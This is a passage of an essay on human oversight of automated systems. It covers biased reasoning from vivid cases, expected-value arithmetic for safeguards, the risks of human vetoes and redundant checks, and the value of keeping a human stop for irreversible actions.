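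Adding a human overseer also removed the difference. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, participants rated the likelihood of errors by a fully automatic system in Ohio at 5.39. The rating fell to 4.30 if a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help, about the same as the 4.60 for a person alone. Participants had no information about how many errors the overseer would catch, so officials could restore public confidence by appointing a reviewer even if that reviewer approved everything.

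Some errors also affect people's confidence more than they should. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes experiments in which Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans. People therefore infer too much from an AI's failure at a task humans find easy or its success at one they find hard.

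Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, although almost any attentive driver would have recognised her as one. Software can fail at this task and still do well at others, but the error makes it look hopeless in general. Judging general ability from one task can also lead people to trust AI too much. A model that solves a difficult mathematical problem may seem too clever to misread a cargo manifest.

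People can also blame a machine less than a person for an error and still be less willing to use it again. The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" among the causes of aversion to algorithms, meaning that people react more negatively to an algorithm's error than to a person's. But Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people felt less moral outrage about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

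### Making a rule from one case

A famous incident often leads people to demand a new rule. The rule will govern many future cases, but its writers have one in mind. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* describes this problem in common-law courts, where judges make general rules while settling particular disputes. An unusual case can seem typical because it is the one in front of the judge. Schauer compares this to buying insurance soon after a hurricane, when people overestimate the chance of another.

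The cases that reach a court are also a biased sample. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 990 of 1,000 disputes and the wrong result in ten. If 1% of the 990 and half of the ten go to court, a judge will see about ten good results and five bad ones. The rule fails in 1% of all disputes but in a third of those the judge sees, so the judge may replace a good rule with a worse one.

Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, replies that people who make rules in the abstract often fail to foresee how others will apply them. The US Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the Mafia, but people later used it against tobacco companies and protesters at abortion clinics. Rachlinski thinks neither bottom-up nor top-down lawmaking is always better.

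Concrete cases can also help people reason. In one puzzle, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show E, F, 3 and 8. People must choose which two to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. The answer is E and 8, because only those cards could break the rule, but many people choose E and 3. Fewer than 25% solve abstract versions of this puzzle, while about 75% succeed when the task is to check who in a bar is old enough to drink alcohol.

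Collecting rescues is a poor way to test the rule that overseers catch serious errors, because a rescue can't show the rule to be false. It would be better to examine a set of serious errors, or occasions when the overseer did nothing, because either could include a serious error that the overseer missed.

The Überlingen collision supports Rachlinski's point, since one accident was enough to show that the contradictory rules for pilots were dangerous.

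*Judges as Rulemakers*, by Sherwin, suggests that judges can reduce the influence of a single case by studying many earlier ones. Schauer recommends deciding the first case narrowly and waiting for more experience before making a broad rule. After the 1983 alarm, a narrow rule might have barred acting on warnings from this type of satellite alone until engineers had solved the problem of reflected sunlight. A rule that a human must approve every military decision would have gone far beyond the evidence.

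### Weak evidence and large stakes

Waiting for more cases is risky if the next one could be a catastrophe. A small change in belief can then justify a large change in policy, because a decision also depends on what is at stake.

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000,000 units and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the expected loss is 1,000. A safeguard that works would halve that chance and cut the expected loss by 500. If we think the safeguard has a 10% chance of working, it is worth 50. If a rescue raises our estimate to 15%, it is worth 75. At a price of 60, we should now buy it, although we would have rejected it before.

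Raising the probability from 10% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. In the control-room example, the story from an enthusiast who searched 100 shifts for a rescue had this ratio, so even a carefully selected story can change the decision, but only when the decision is already close.

| Price of the safeguard | How likely it must be to work | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
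| 20 | 4% | None, since it is already worth buying |
| 60 | 12% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 40% | 6 |
| 400 | 80% | 36 |

A government can therefore act on a story without being convinced by it. An official may be right to add a check because it adds little burden and the stakes are high, but would be claiming too much by saying that the 1983 alarm proves the check works.

The argument can also justify too much, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is large enough. It depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the safeguard is worth only 37.5 units even after the rescue, and buying it for 60 is a mistake. The money might also do more good if spent on a different safeguard that costs 60 and is worth 200, even if nobody has a moving story about it.

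### When the safeguard is a human veto

This calculation suits a smoke detector better than a human veto, because famous cases support both sides of the argument about a veto. Suppose Petrov's story raises someone's confidence in a veto from 10% to 15%. They then learn that Lieutenant Tyler dismissed the radar report at Pearl Harbor, and they consider this equally strong evidence against a veto. Their confidence returns to 10%, and the veto is no longer worth its price of 60. A person who hears only one of these stories may choose the wrong policy.

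A veto can also do harm, which lowers its value. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the veto halves the risk of disaster, and some further chance that it raises the risk by half. Each percentage point of that second chance lowers the veto's value by 5 units. At 3%, the value falls from 75 to 60, and the veto is no longer clearly worth adopting. At 15%, the value is zero. Someone who uses a rescue case to defend a veto therefore also needs evidence that vetoes rarely backfire.

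Safeguards can also interact badly with each other. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of the safety of American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives an example involving the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying nearby so that, if contact with the base was lost, commanders could find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked it.

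In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. None of the bombs caused a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have cut off contact with the base, and commanders might have mistaken the accident for the attack the bomber was there to watch for.

This is another vivid case, but one case is enough to support Sagan's claim that a safeguard can create a new danger. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he adds that people may become less careful when they know someone else is also checking. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of errors. Two such reviewers whose mistakes were independent would together catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

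People and machines can also weaken each other's checks. Uber delayed its car's automatic braking partly because an operator was there to brake. Adding a human veto may therefore reduce safety if engineers respond by making the machine less cautious.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to keep a human able to stop a system. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be worth giving up some benefit now to keep an option open when we expect to learn more later. They were writing about developing wild land, but the argument also applies to machines whose faults we may discover only after we start using them.

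Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe and producing a gain of 100 units, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 2,000. On average, using it loses 110 units (90 − 200), so we should not use it. If a person could always stop it in time to limit the loss to 100, using it would gain 80 units on average (90 − 10).

But if the person succeeds only half the time, the average result is a loss of 15. This is better than using the system without a human stop, but worse than not using it at all. The person must succeed at least 58% of the time for the system to be worth using. A stop is more valuable when the harm can't be undone, but we still need to know how often it would work.

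Stopping must also leave things in a safe state. In 1983, holding fire kept more options open than launching did, because Soviet leaders could still retaliate later but could not recall a missile. But a pilot who has lost both engines cannot pause the flight, and a ship's crew that holds fire against a real missile may not get another chance to shoot it down. The fact that a nuclear launch cannot be undone is a good reason to let people prevent one, but not to let them start one on their own judgment.

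A coded lock or a mandatory delay can also prevent an irreversible action, so the safeguard doesn't always have to be a person. A person may still be useful because designers can't foresee every fault, but only if they see more than the model's summary and have time to question it.

Removing a human overseer can be hard to reverse. If the overseer turns out to be necessary, the organisation may have to wait years for someone new to gain the same skills, whereas it can remove an unnecessary post later. When the evidence is weak, this is a reason to remove human control in stages and keep people in practice meanwhile, provided that their vetoes do little harm.
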